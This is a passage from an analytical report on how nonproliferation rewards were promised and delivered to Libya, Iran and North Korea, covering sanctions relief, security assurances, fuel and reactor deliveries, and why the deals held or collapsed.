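People who worked on the American side give different accounts of the offer. Leverett says the United States explicitly offered to end its sanctions once Libya had verifiably dismantled its weapons projects. William Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff, describes a vaguer offer in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017). He writes that Bush's terms were that Libya could rejoin "the community of nations" if it declared and irreversibly dismantled its programmes, and that the United States would promise nothing further. At the last meeting before the announcement, in London on 16 December 2003, the Libyans tried to begin with the lifting of sanctions, but Robert Joseph, the senior American present, told them they were not there to discuss that.

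The two accounts are compatible. American diplomats had been telling Libya since the Clinton administration that the sanctions depended on its weapons, so both sides could take that part of the bargain for granted in London. They seem to have settled nothing beyond that. The American negotiators had no formal written instructions, and the text the two sides argued over line by line was Libya's public statement of what it would do.

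Security assurances were the vaguest part of what Libya received. During the 2003 talks the Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other guarantees, and the Americans and British replied that Libya must give up its weapons first. When Gaddafi told Blair by telephone that he feared an American attack if he admitted to having the weapons, Blair assured him that the two governments would "respond positively" to a clear statement. In June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in which each promised not to threaten or use force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence". The United States never put such a promise in writing.

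### The uranium held back in 2009

Libya's last HEU was 5.2 kilograms in spent fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor at Tajoura, near Tripoli. That is about a fifth of the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb, as a rule of thumb. The United States and Russia had arranged to fly the fuel to Russia in November 2009, in seven five-tonne casks. On 20 November, Libyan officials ordered the preparations to stop. The Russian plane came anyway, waited on the ground and left empty on 25 November.

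According to The Moscow Times' *Memos Reveal U.S.-Libya Standoff Over Uranium* (2010), the public learned of the dispute a year later, when WikiLeaks released the American embassy's cables to a Lebanese newspaper. The casks were built for transport, not storage. In U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* (2009), American experts warned that within three months the fuel could heat up enough to crack the casks and release radioactive material. They had seen only one armed guard at the site. Libya's leverage therefore came mostly from the danger of an accident or a theft, and an accident would have harmed Libya first.

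Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam explained the decision to the American ambassador on 27 November. Libya was "fed up" with the pace of the relationship, he said, and had given up its weapons on condition of "compensation" that had not come. His list, in U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment From U.S. In Return For* (2009), included:

- American weapons and other military equipment, and military and security cooperation
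- civil nuclear cooperation, including a regional centre for nuclear medicine
- a trade and investment agreement and an end to double taxation
- help with the cost of destroying Libya's chemical weapons, for which the plant alone would cost about $25 million
- payment for the centrifuges, which the United States had taken away

He was especially bitter about arms. He said Egypt received millions of dollars in American military aid without accepting the missile limits that Libya had accepted, while Libya had weakened its own defences and still could not buy replacements. He also called it a "big insult to the Leader" that the centrifuges had gone to the United States instead of into the IAEA's care.

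The ambassador, Gene Cretz, did not accept that the United States had broken its word, and he blamed much of the delay on Libya. Its officials had spent months delaying an agreement required for arms sales, had been slow to answer on the trade agreement, and had held up visas for the Americans working on the nuclear medicine centre. In August Saif had accompanied the convicted Lockerbie bomber, Abdel Basset al-Megrahi, home to a hero's welcome, after which the Americans had put the relationship on a "low-burner". Saif's complaint about chemical weapons was also one-sided. According to Bollfrass's *Libya Backs Out of CW Destruction Agreement*, Libya had cancelled in June 2007 an American contract to help destroy the weapons, because it disliked the terms on liability, cost-sharing and ownership of the equipment.

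Saif's list should be read with some caution. It survives only in the embassy's notes, and he had just returned to politics and wanted to show that he could fix things. Some of the items came from a "roadmap" for cooperation that he said the two sides had agreed in 2008, so not everything on the list could have been part of the 2003 bargain. But the complaint illustrates Baldwin's point about baselines. By 2009 Libya had been trading freely for five years and no longer counted that as a reward, so it focused on what it still lacked. The Americans were still thinking of what they had already given.

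Saif's only condition for releasing the uranium was a message to his father reaffirming the American commitment. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton telephoned Libya's foreign minister, Musa Kusa, on 3 December, and a Libyan official told the embassy that her call had met the request, but Libya did not tell Russia until 15 December that the shipment could go ahead. U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libya HEU Update* (2009) reports that Cretz told Kusa the United States would be better placed to discuss the wider relationship after the fuel had gone. The casks left on 21 December, which left Libya with no HEU to withhold in a later disagreement. Libya had received a phone call, a letter and the prospect of more talks, but none of the items on Saif's list. U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Final HEU Shipment Departs Libya* (2009) declared Libya's nuclear commitments complete and said that any centrifuges that had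 reached the United States had been destroyed, so Libya could not get them back.

### The intervention of 2011

Protests against Gaddafi turned into civil war in February 2011. On 17 March, as his forces advanced on rebel-held Benghazi, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. American, British and French strikes began two days later. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

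American leaders hardly considered the 2003 bargain when they made this decision. Pauly compared the memoirs of six participants, including President Obama and Clinton, and found that only three of the memoirs mention nonproliferation. Obama recalls "a few younger staffers" worrying that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, and the discussion then moved on.

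North Korea and Iran drew that lesson within days. On 22 March 2011 a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that Libya's disarmament had turned out to be a method of aggression, in which the United States persuaded a country to disarm by promising security and better relations, then attacked it. A day earlier Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had told a crowd in Mashhad that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West, and invited them to compare Libya's position with Iran's.

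These statements show how the two governments used Libya's example, but they are weak evidence that it changed their policies. North Korea had already tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, and Khamenei was defending a programme that Iran had kept going through years of sanctions. Even so, the example gave officials in both countries a strong argument against colleagues who favoured a deal. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, lists the air campaign among the American actions that have made nonproliferation promises harder to believe. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) says Libya received "informal security assurances" along with sanctions relief.

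One reply is that nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi's rule. The United States had offered Libya sanctions relief and better relations, and delivered both. It had turned down the request for a guarantee in 2003, and Bush's public promise to help build a freer Libya depended on "internal reform". On this view, the intervention was a response to a civil war and a threat to civilians, and would have happened even if Libya had never had centrifuges. The accounts of the White House debate support that last point, since the nuclear bargain played almost no part in the discussion.

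The reply works better for the United States than for Britain, which had signed the 2006 letter and, Pauly says, reneged on it. Britain could answer that the letter copies the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which has always allowed action authorised by the Security Council. That is a reasonable defence of strikes to protect Benghazi. It is a weaker defence of seven months of bombing that ended with the government's fall, because the Council had authorised the protection of civilians and had said nothing about removing Gaddafi.

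The reply also does not address the fear that Gaddafi expressed in 2003. American negotiators had told his officials that they had no interest in overthrowing him, which was probably true at the time but did not bind the next president. William Burns, who had led some of the early talks and was a senior State Department official in 2011, later wrote that Gaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons. But after Gaddafi's fall, Libya's interim government found several hundred shells and bombs filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

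## How much sanctions relief reached Iran between 2013 and 2018?

Unlike Libya, Iran had a written schedule for its rewards. In November 2013 it signed an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran halted or reversed the most sensitive parts of its nuclear programme for six months, and in return it could collect $4.2 billion of its own oil money in eight instalments. The relief under the full agreement, the JCPOA, was much larger and began in January 2016. Iran's oil exports recovered almost completely, but large international banks avoided doing business with the country, and investment fell far short of what it needed. The United States withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018.

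### Eight instalments

By late 2013, sanctions had blocked or restricted Iran's access to about $100 billion of its foreign reserves. The interim agreement released a small part of this on the schedule below, taken from OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2014).

| Date in 2014 | Amount | Step the IAEA had to confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | – |
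| 1 March | $450 million | Iran has diluted half of the near-20 per cent uranium it agreed to dilute |
| 7 March | $550 million | – |
| 10 April | $550 million | – |
| 15 April | $450 million | Iran has diluted all of that uranium |
| 14 May | $550 million | – |
| 17 June | $550 million | – |
| 20 July | $550 million | Iran has met all its commitments |

Iran's uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent mattered most because it was the closest it had to bomb material. Iran agreed to dilute half of it and turn the other half into oxide powder for reactor fuel. All eight payments also depended on Iran keeping its other promises, so if it had stopped diluting in February, it would have collected $550 million and risked losing the rest. If the money had stopped, Iran could have resumed enriching to 20 per cent.

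The first instalment came from funds held in Japan and, according to the US broadcaster VOA, went into an Iranian central bank account in Switzerland. The Arms Control Association lists all eight payments as completed, although Iran reportedly had trouble moving some of the released money to its own banks. A foreign bank could handle an instalment only if the US government had told it in writing that it would not be penalised.

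The package also suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemical exports, gold trade and car industry, and let Iran keep selling about 1 million barrels of oil a day, 60 per cent less than in early 2012. Cohen (2013), the Treasury's senior sanctions official, valued the package at $6 billion to $7 billion in *Testimony of Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence David S. Cohen*. He expected the remaining oil sanctions to cost Iran $30 billion over the same six months.

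Cohen was defending the agreement before a Senate committee, so he had reason to make the relief sound small, and it may have helped Iran more than he suggested. He put inflation at about 40 per cent, and the Congressional Research Service reports that it fell to about 15 per cent under the interim agreement. The rial also steadied after President Hassan Rouhani's election and the signing of the agreement.

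The suspension of trade sanctions was probably worth less to Iran than the cash. It covered only business that a company began and finished within the six months. In OFAC's example, a firm that signed a contract for car kits in January and delivered them on 25 July, five days after the relief expired, could face sanctions. Cohen noted that petrochemical buyers typically want long-term contracts.

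The parties extended the agreement several times. Iran received another $2.8 billion between July and November 2014, in return for turning 25 kilograms of its oxide powder into fuel plates and diluting about three tonnes of its least enriched uranium. After that it received $700 million a month, the same average as in the first six months. At that rate, Iran would have collected almost $17 billion in total by January 2016, when the JCPOA replaced the interim agreement.

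### What the JCPOA lifted

Under the JCPOA, Iran had to complete its main nuclear steps before the new relief began. On 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done so, and the United Nations, the European Union and the United States eased their sanctions the same day.

The EU ended its ban on Iranian oil and gas, allowed European companies to insure the cargoes, and unfroze the assets of Iran's central bank. In February Iranian banks rejoined SWIFT, the Brussels-based network that carries payment messages between banks. Steptoe's *JCPOA Implementation Day Ushers in Extensive, but Still Risk-Fraught, Iran Sanctions Relief* described the European relief as broader than the American relief, because it ended all the EU's nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions and left mainly an arms embargo and measures against proliferation. Separate European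 sanctions over human rights and terrorism also remained.

The American relief applied mostly to foreigners. The United States lifted secondary sanctions on Iran's banking, energy, shipping, insurance, metals and car industries, and took more than 400 people and organisations off its sanctions lists. An Italian refiner could now buy Iranian oil without risking American penalties, but American refiners still could not. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) describes three exceptions to the American trade embargo. Companies could apply to sell Iran passenger aircraft, foreign subsidiaries of American companies could do some business there, and Americans could import Iranian carpets and foods such as pistachios and caviar.

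The United States kept more than 200 Iranian or Iran-linked people and organisations on its sanctions list. It also kept its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and ballistic missiles, and those on the Revolutionary Guard Corps.

According to the U.S. Treasury and State Departments' *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016), several of the waivers of the statutory sanctions lasted 120 or 180 days. The 120-day waiver covered the 2011 law on dealings with Iran's central bank, on which the oil trade depended. A president had to renew it about three times a year and could bring the sanctions back by letting it lapse. Keeping it in force until October 2023, the latest date for the United States to seek repeal, would have taken about two dozen waiver periods.

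The Obama administration renewed all the waivers for the longest periods the laws allowed on 18 January 2017, two days before it left office.

### What reached Iran

Sanctions relief succeeded most clearly in oil. Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 and about 1.1 million under sanctions. After Implementation Day, its exports returned almost to the 2011 level, and its production rose from less than 3 million barrels a day to nearly 4 million. European buyers, who had taken about a quarter of Iran's exports in 2011, began returning in March 2016.

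Iran also regained access to its reserves, although only about half the money was usable. It had around $115 billion in foreign banks when the sanctions were lifted, but it needed about $60 billion of that to pay creditors such as China and to cover bad loans to Iranian energy companies. In May 2016 the Congressional Research Service put the usable amount at nearly $60 billion. Iranian officials said in February 2016 that they had access to the funds, and Iran kept most of the money abroad to pay for imports.

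Iran's economy grew by about 7 per cent in the year to March 2017, probably in large part because of oil. Non-oil exports also grew significantly faster after the nuclear sanctions ended, according to *Political Agreements and Exporting Activities* (Dadpay and Tabrizy, 2020), which compared Iranian industries over time.

Some of this reached households. According to Responsible Statecraft (2021), real wages in the first quarter of 2016 were 11.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, and rose another 8 per cent by the first quarter of 2017. The JCPOA relief began halfway through January 2016, so it cannot explain much of the first increase. Lower inflation is a more likely cause.

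Aircraft were a more visible reward, because sanctions had left Iran with an old and unsafe fleet. Iran Air ordered 80 planes from Boeing, 100 from Airbus and 20 from the smaller European manufacturer ATR. By August 2018 it had received three from Airbus, 13 from ATR and none from Boeing. Even the European planes needed American licences, because they contained American parts.

Foreign companies announced many investments, but most were small compared with what Iran needed. Peugeot put $400 million more into Iranian car production, Citroën agreed to a $300 million deal, and Renault announced a plant to build 150,000 cars a year. In the oil industry alone, Iran estimated that it needed $130 billion to $145 billion of new investment by 2020 just to stop its production capacity from falling. Shell and several Asian companies signed memoranda to assess oilfields, but these did not commit them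 to developing any. Investors also tended to deal with conglomerates backed by the Iranian state, so private Iranian businesses may have gained less.

### Why the large banks stayed away

Some smaller banks were willing to handle Iranian business, but most of the largest European banks were not. This overcompliance held back much of the investment that Iran had expected, because a factory or an oilfield needs years of loans and transfers, while a tanker of oil needs one payment.

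One obstacle was that the United States still restricted dollar payments for Iran. When a bank in Paris sends dollars to a bank in Dubai, the payment normally passes through accounts at American banks, a process called clearing. Until November 2008, the United States let American banks clear payments for Iran that began and ended at foreign banks. The JCPOA did not restore that permission. A foreign bank could pay Iran using dollars it already held abroad, but had to make sure no part of the transaction involved the United States.

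Even the US government had to work around the American regulations that barred direct dollar transfers to Iranian banks. On 17 January 2016 it agreed to pay Iran $1.7 billion, including interest, to settle a dispute over weapons that Iran had paid for before its 1979 revolution and never received. It sent the money in other currencies with the help of the Dutch and Swiss central banks, which commercial banks did not have.

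The remaining sanctions were another difficulty. A bank that financed an Iranian factory had to be sure that nobody involved was on the American sanctions list or acting for the Revolutionary Guard. This was hard to check, because government-linked conglomerates owned much of the economy and Iran's financial system was opaque. OFAC told European banks that they could deal with Iran's central bank even if it had listed customers, as long as they kept out of any transaction involving those customers.

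Banks also remembered past penalties. The day before Cohen testified in 2013, the Royal Bank of Scotland agreed to pay $33 million over apparent violations that included removing references to sanctioned places from payment messages. A bank could also lose access to the American financial system, which would cost it far more. Suppose a bank expected to earn $5 million a year from Iran and saw a 1 per cent annual risk of losing $1 billion. Its expected loss would be $10 million a year, so it would make sense to stay out even though a penalty was unlikely.

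The risk was hard to estimate because it depended on the next American president. Arnold & Porter's *Implementation Day Iran Sanction Relief Arrives* warned clients in January 2016 that a new president could issue sanctions in January 2017 that effectively rolled back some of the relief. It also noted that OFAC had imposed new sanctions over Iran's missile programme the day after Implementation Day. The JCPOA allowed this, but it is unlikely to have encouraged banks to do business with Iran.

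### Attempts to reassure them

In 2013 Cohen warned every bank and business thinking of testing American resolve that "We are watching closely". Two years later the same government needed the banks to be less fearful. Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for this kind of trade-off, in which making a threat believable weakens the promise not to carry it out.

The Obama administration met European officials and bankers to encourage banks to resume business with Iran. In May 2016 the American, British, French and German foreign ministers and the EU's foreign policy chief said jointly that they would not stand in the way of permitted business with Iran. In June, OFAC confirmed that American banks could keep working with foreign banks that dealt with Iranian banks not on its sanctions list, and in October it clarified that foreign banks could handle dollar payments for Iran outside the American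 financial system.

These clarifications removed some legal doubts but did not protect a bank that made a mistake. OFAC also noted that its answers were "explanatory only" and did "not have the force of law". In the spring of 2016 Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew suggested that the administration might license foreign clearing houses to obtain dollars for trade with Iran, but it left office without doing so.

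Governments could have taken on some of the risk. In its 2019 commentary, CNAS recommended government export credits and guarantees to make future relief more useful. A guarantee would help a company whose Iranian customer failed to pay, but it would not protect a European bank from losing access to the United States.

### Was the relief withheld?

Iranian officials said the United States had not delivered what it promised. They argued that paragraph 24 of the JCPOA required the United States to remove any restrictions that kept Iran from enjoying the full benefits of sanctions relief, including those that denied it access to dollars. American officials replied that they had lifted every sanction they had agreed to lift, and that private banks made their own decisions.

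The wording of the JCPOA gave the United States the stronger case in 2016. Paragraph 24 provides for talks if Iran believes that another nuclear-related sanction is blocking the agreed relief, and for action if the parties agree that lifting it is appropriate. The US trade embargo was older and broader than the nuclear dispute, and the agreement left it in place apart from the three listed exceptions. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the agreement did not require the United States to license dollar clearing.

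Iran had dismantled centrifuges to gain trade and investment, but American sanctions could keep banks away even after the United States had lifted most of them. Responsible Statecraft argued that Iranian officials were right to complain, and that by the end of 2017 Iran was clearly not heading towards the economic normalisation envisaged in the agreement. Iran was responsible for some of the causes, including its weak controls on money laundering, which worried foreign banks.

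Iran's complaint became more persuasive after Donald Trump took office in January 2017. In paragraph 29 of the nuclear deal, the United States had agreed not to pursue policies specifically intended to harm the normalisation of trade with Iran. Trump kept renewing the sanctions waivers but threatened to end them, and Iranian leaders and some outside experts said the threats were stopping companies from investing.

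Sanctions relief helped Rouhani win re-election in May 2017, but economic grievances were a large part of the protests that broke out that December. His foreign minister, Javad Zarif, had hoped the agreement would be a "solid foundation" for relations with the United States, according to the Stimson Center's *An Acute Power Imbalance Helped Doom the Iran Nuclear Deal*.

### The withdrawal and INSTEX

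On 12 January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers but said he would not do so again unless Congress and the European governments fixed what he saw as the agreement's flaws. The waiver covering the oil trade was due to expire on 12 May. Iranians reacted before any sanction returned. By mid-April the rial had fallen to about 60,000 to the dollar, from about 35,000 after the interim agreement.

Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Foreign companies had up to 180 days to end their business with Iran, and the last of the lifted American sanctions returned in November. The United States at first allowed some countries to keep buying reduced amounts of Iranian oil. In April 2019 it announced that these exceptions would end on 2 May, to push Iran's oil exports as close to zero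 as possible, the Congressional Research Service reported.

According to *Iran Under Sanctions*, Iran's real income per person fell by about 14 per cent over 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate of decline between 2012 and 2015. So the renewed sanctions hurt more than the earlier ones, even though the United States imposed them alone.

The EU kept its sanctions relief legally in force, and in August 2018 it updated a law forbidding European companies to obey the American sanctions. Large companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. The United States had therefore made most of the European relief worthless without European consent.

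Britain, France and Germany then tried to build a payment channel that avoided both dollars and large banks. In January 2019 they set up a company in Paris called the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, or INSTEX. It was meant to match sales in opposite directions so that no money would have to cross the Iranian border. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller, and an Iranian counterpart to INSTEX would arrange for the medicine's importer to pay the pistachio grower.

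INSTEX could work only if Europe bought roughly as much from Iran through the channel as it sold. But Iran's main export was oil, which INSTEX did not handle for fear of American sanctions. It concentrated on food and medicine, which those sanctions already exempted, but companies still worried about American penalties for trading in them. It completed its first transaction, an export of medical goods to Iran, in March 2020.

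International Crisis Group (2021) gave European governments much of the credit for the JCPOA surviving, "if barely", to the end of Trump's first term. By then Iran had begun to exceed the agreement's nuclear limits. INSTEX completed only one transaction before its European shareholders closed it in 2023, blaming Iranian obstruction.

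## Why did the rewards offered to North Korea fail to hold?

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors and the processing plant that could make plutonium for bombs. In return the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, yearly shipments of fuel oil and steps towards normal relations. The oil usually arrived a few months late, and the reactors were never delivered. The deal, known as the Agreed Framework, lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Later attempts in 2005–2008 and 2019 failed over who should move first.

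### What each side promised

Plutonium is the main alternative to HEU as bomb material. It forms in uranium fuel inside a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2003), North Korea had a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and a small reactor there that could make about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one bomb. It was also building two much larger reactors. In May 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor, containing enough plutonium for four to six bombs, and refused to let the IAEA inspect them.

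The United States proposed UN sanctions. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, then offered a freeze to former President Jimmy Carter, reportedly after China told Kim it would not veto a first round of sanctions. The Clinton administration dropped its proposal and opened talks.

Under the agreement of 21 October 1994, North Korea would stop running and building its reactors and keep the fuel rods in storage, under IAEA monitoring. The United States would organise a consortium to supply two light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor that is less useful for making bombs. Until the first was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, about 45 per cent of its needs in 1996. The oil was supposed to replace the energy lost through the freeze. But satellite photographs reportedly showed no power lines at the existing reactors, so the oil was probably a gain rather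 than compensation, at least at first.

Conventional power stations would have been cheaper than the reactors promised to North Korea, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that the reactors' cost and slow construction would tie the United States and its allies to North Korea's energy supply for many years. *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence 2020) likewise argues that the reactors were more than a bribe, because they also had to make the promise of normal relations believable. On this view, a government that spends billions on building reactors in another country shows that it expects to maintain relations with that country. An idle construction site would suggest the opposite, and North Korea could see whether work was progressing.

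The American negotiators had promised North Korea reactors that other countries would mostly pay for. The reactors would cost about $5 billion, of which South Korea eventually agreed to pay $3.22 billion and Japan $1 billion through the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium set up in March 1995. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton told Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son and successor, that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and oil. If they failed to arrive for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would seek to provide them from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress".

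### How late were the rewards?

The dates below come mainly from Niksch and from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the congressional audit office on the oil deliveries.

| Reward | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lower barriers to trade and investment | By 21 January 1995 | Limited easing on 20 January 1995; Clinton ordered an end to most economic sanctions in June 2000 |
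| First 150,000 tonnes of oil | October 1995 | Complete in October 1995 |
| 500,000 tonnes for 1996 | October 1996 | Complete in October 1996 |
| 500,000 tonnes for 1997 | October 1997 | Complete in January 1998 |
| 500,000 tonnes for 1998 | October 1998 | Complete in February 1999 |
| Two light-water reactors | Target of 2003 | Groundbreaking in August 1997; foundations in August 2002; KEDO abandoned the project in 2006 |
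| Liaison offices in both capitals | None | Never opened |

The oil was late mostly because KEDO kept running out of money. Congress gave KEDO the $22 million that the Clinton administration requested for the 1996 fiscal year, but that year's oil cost $67 million. Other governments had to contribute the rest, and KEDO borrowed when they did not. By May 1997 it owed about $46 million. In September 1998 the State Department moved that year's delivery deadline to the end of December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block* (1998), and KEDO missed the new deadline too.

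Fuel oil deliveries were also erratic. KEDO shipped 103,500 tonnes in October 1996 and nothing in some other months, although North Korea had little room to store the oil. North Korean officials asked for a fixed timetable and received a provisional one in February 1999, with a warning that it depended on foreign legislatures. They caused some of the delay by asking at the last minute for deliveries to go elsewhere. Even so, North Korea had received nearly 1.9 million tonnes by July 1999, and the shipments continued until late 2002.

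The reactors fell much further behind. The governments in KEDO did not agree on how to divide the cost until November 1998, and Japan had suspended its participation earlier that autumn after North Korea launched a long-range rocket. In June 2002 the Congressional Research Service reported that completion was generally expected "well beyond 2010", while the Arms Control Association later estimated that the first reactor would be ready in 2008 at the earliest. KEDO also refused to pay the estimated $750 million needed to modernise North Korea's electricity grid, so it is unclear how much of the power North Korea could have used.

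Inspections were another obstacle, besides money and construction. Before KEDO delivered the key nuclear components, North Korea had to let the IAEA establish how much plutonium it had made in the past. It had refused such an inspection in 1993, and in August 2002 a Japanese newspaper reported that North Korea would allow none for at least three more years, as the Arms Control Association noted. KEDO would therefore have had to stop and wait even if construction had been on schedule.

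The early sanctions relief came on time but was small. It allowed telephone links, American credit cards, news offices, some bank transfers and imports of magnesite, a mineral used in steelmaking. North Korea wanted the whole embargo lifted. It got broader relief only after agreeing in September 1999 to stop testing long-range missiles, which the 1994 agreement had not mentioned. North Korean officials could see this as making a second concession for the same reward, whereas in the American view the first concession had never entitled North Korea to that much relief.

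The United States and North Korea had settled most of the technical arrangements for the liaison offices by April 1995, but North Korea then hesitated to complete them. The United States had tied full relations to North Korea's missile programme and to the troops it kept near the South Korean border.

### What did the freeze achieve?

The freeze stopped North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until the end of 2002. By Niksch's figures, the small reactor could have made enough for about eight bombs in that time, and the stored fuel rods held enough for another four to six. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, estimated that the larger reactors, had they been finished, could together have produced enough for nearly 30 bombs a year. The United States paid fairly little for this, as the oil cost all donors together about $222 million up to July 1999.

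But the freeze was easy to reverse. American negotiators had wanted the fuel rods taken to another country but dropped that demand during the talks. North Korea would dismantle its existing reactors only as the new ones were completed. Ukraine had shipped its warheads out by train and could not get them back, whereas North Korea kept everything it needed to start again, including one or two bombs' worth of plutonium that American intelligence believed it had separated before 1994.

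The agreement also left North Korea another way to make a bomb, using enriched uranium. Monitors watched the plutonium sites, but an enrichment plant could be hidden elsewhere. North Korea reportedly obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan in exchange for missile technology. It had therefore kept the part of the agreement that inspectors could see while preparing a substitute for its plutonium program.

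### Did North Korea cheat, or did the United States under-deliver?

In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly confronted North Korean officials with evidence of the enrichment programme, and the Bush administration announced that they had admitted it. In November KEDO decided to suspend oil deliveries from December. North Korea said it would restart Yongbyon, expelled the IAEA's monitors and, in January 2003, announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

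The text of the agreement gives good support to the American argument that North Korea broke it first. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but North Korea had also promised to remain in the NPT under inspection and to take steps to carry out a 1991 accord with South Korea that banned enrichment. The United States was late in providing the reactors, but the agreement set only a "target date" for them. The Bush administration was hostile to North Korea before October 2002, but it had not yet stopped the main rewards. President Bush included North Korea in his "axis of evil" in January 2002 and refused in March to certify that North Korea was complying, yet the United States continued to fund KEDO, and Congress approved $95 million for it for that fiscal year.

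North Korea argues that it gave up real capacity and received only a building site in return. On 13 August 2002, two months before the American announcement, its foreign ministry complained that the United States had only just begun preparing the ground for reactors due in 2003, and hinted that North Korea might leave the agreement. Some scholars also blame the slow construction of the reactors. Pauly (2025) reports that view in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, but adds in a footnote that "North Korea cheated anyway".

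Whether North Korea cheated in response to broken promises depends on when the cheating started. Niksch dates the deal with Pakistan to about 1995. The oil was arriving on time then and no reactor deadline had slipped, so North Korea could hardly have been reacting to broken promises. *Normalization by Other Means* instead dates the start of uranium enrichment to when the reactors fell behind schedule. The evidence of a larger effort does date from later. American agencies reportedly learned of the programme in 1998 or 1999, and the CIA reported that North Korea tried to buy large quantities of centrifuge-related material in late 2001.

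Both accounts could be partly right. North Korea may have started the programme early on a small scale, as insurance, and expanded it as the reactors fell further behind schedule. The delays would then help explain why the programme grew, but not why it began. The public evidence also does not rule out that North Korea would have expanded it however quickly KEDO had built the reactors.

The American response probably made the immediate danger worse. The CIA thought North Korea could make a bomb from enriched uranium in 2004, but the stored fuel rods could yield four to six plutonium bombs within about six months. Stopping the oil to punish the uranium programme removed the main reward North Korea was actually receiving for freezing the faster plutonium programme. South Korea reportedly argued against the suspension. In January 2003, the Bush administration said it "will not provide quid pro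 quos" for obligations North Korea already had, an answer to the worry that rewards invite extortion. VOA reported that the administration asked Congress for $3.5 million for KEDO's administrative costs and nothing for oil or reactors. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

### Smaller steps, 2005 to 2008

The next attempt came in talks among the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the six governments agreed to proceed "action for action". But days earlier, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small Macau bank that handled North Korean money, as a money-laundering concern. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and banks elsewhere began to turn away North Korean business. North Korea boycotted the talks and demanded its money back.

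In February 2007 the United States agreed to settle the matter within 30 days, and North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon within 60. Commercial banks were unwilling to handle the money, even with American encouragement, so it was not transferred until June, through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank. North Korea shut down the reactor in July. The sum was little more than a third of what the oil had cost in 1996, yet the delay in transferring it held up the nuclear agreement for months.

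After that the exchanges were small and fairly successful. Other governments sent oil as North Korea disabled parts of Yongbyon. By mid-December 2008 the United States had delivered all 200,000 tonnes it had promised, and the other suppliers seemed to be matching their shipments to North Korea's progress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism was harder to divide into instalments. North Korea handed over a declaration of its plutonium work in June 2008, and Bush gave Congress the required 45 days' notice of the removal. When that period ended, the United States delayed the removal and asked for a plan to verify the declaration. North Korea stopped disabling Yongbyon and began to reverse the steps it had taken. On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from the list, relying partly on spoken assurances about inspections.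 In December the talks stalled over putting the inspection terms in writing, and in 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again.

The United States had taken North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism before it had the inspections, but North Korea also had reason to be wary. Samples from Yongbyon could show how much plutonium North Korea had made, and it could never take that information back. The United States could put North Korea back on the list, and did so in November 2017.

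### Hanoi, 2019

The steps proposed in Hanoi in February 2019 were far larger. Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted the main economic sanctions imposed since 2016. President Trump wanted more, including facilities outside Yongbyon, and the summit ended without an agreement. Lawrence's *A Theory of Engagement With North Korea* attributes the failure to a dispute over the order of the first steps.

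Both leaders had reason to refuse the other's offer. The sanctions Kim wanted lifted were most of Trump's leverage, and North Korea could have kept making bomb material elsewhere after giving up Yongbyon. Pauly describes the American offer as sanctions relief, aid and investment if North Korea agreed to denuclearize. Kim would have traded weapons he could not quickly replace for relief from a president who had left the Iran agreement nine months earlier. North Korea also cites Libya as a reason never to disarm.

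### The position in late 2026

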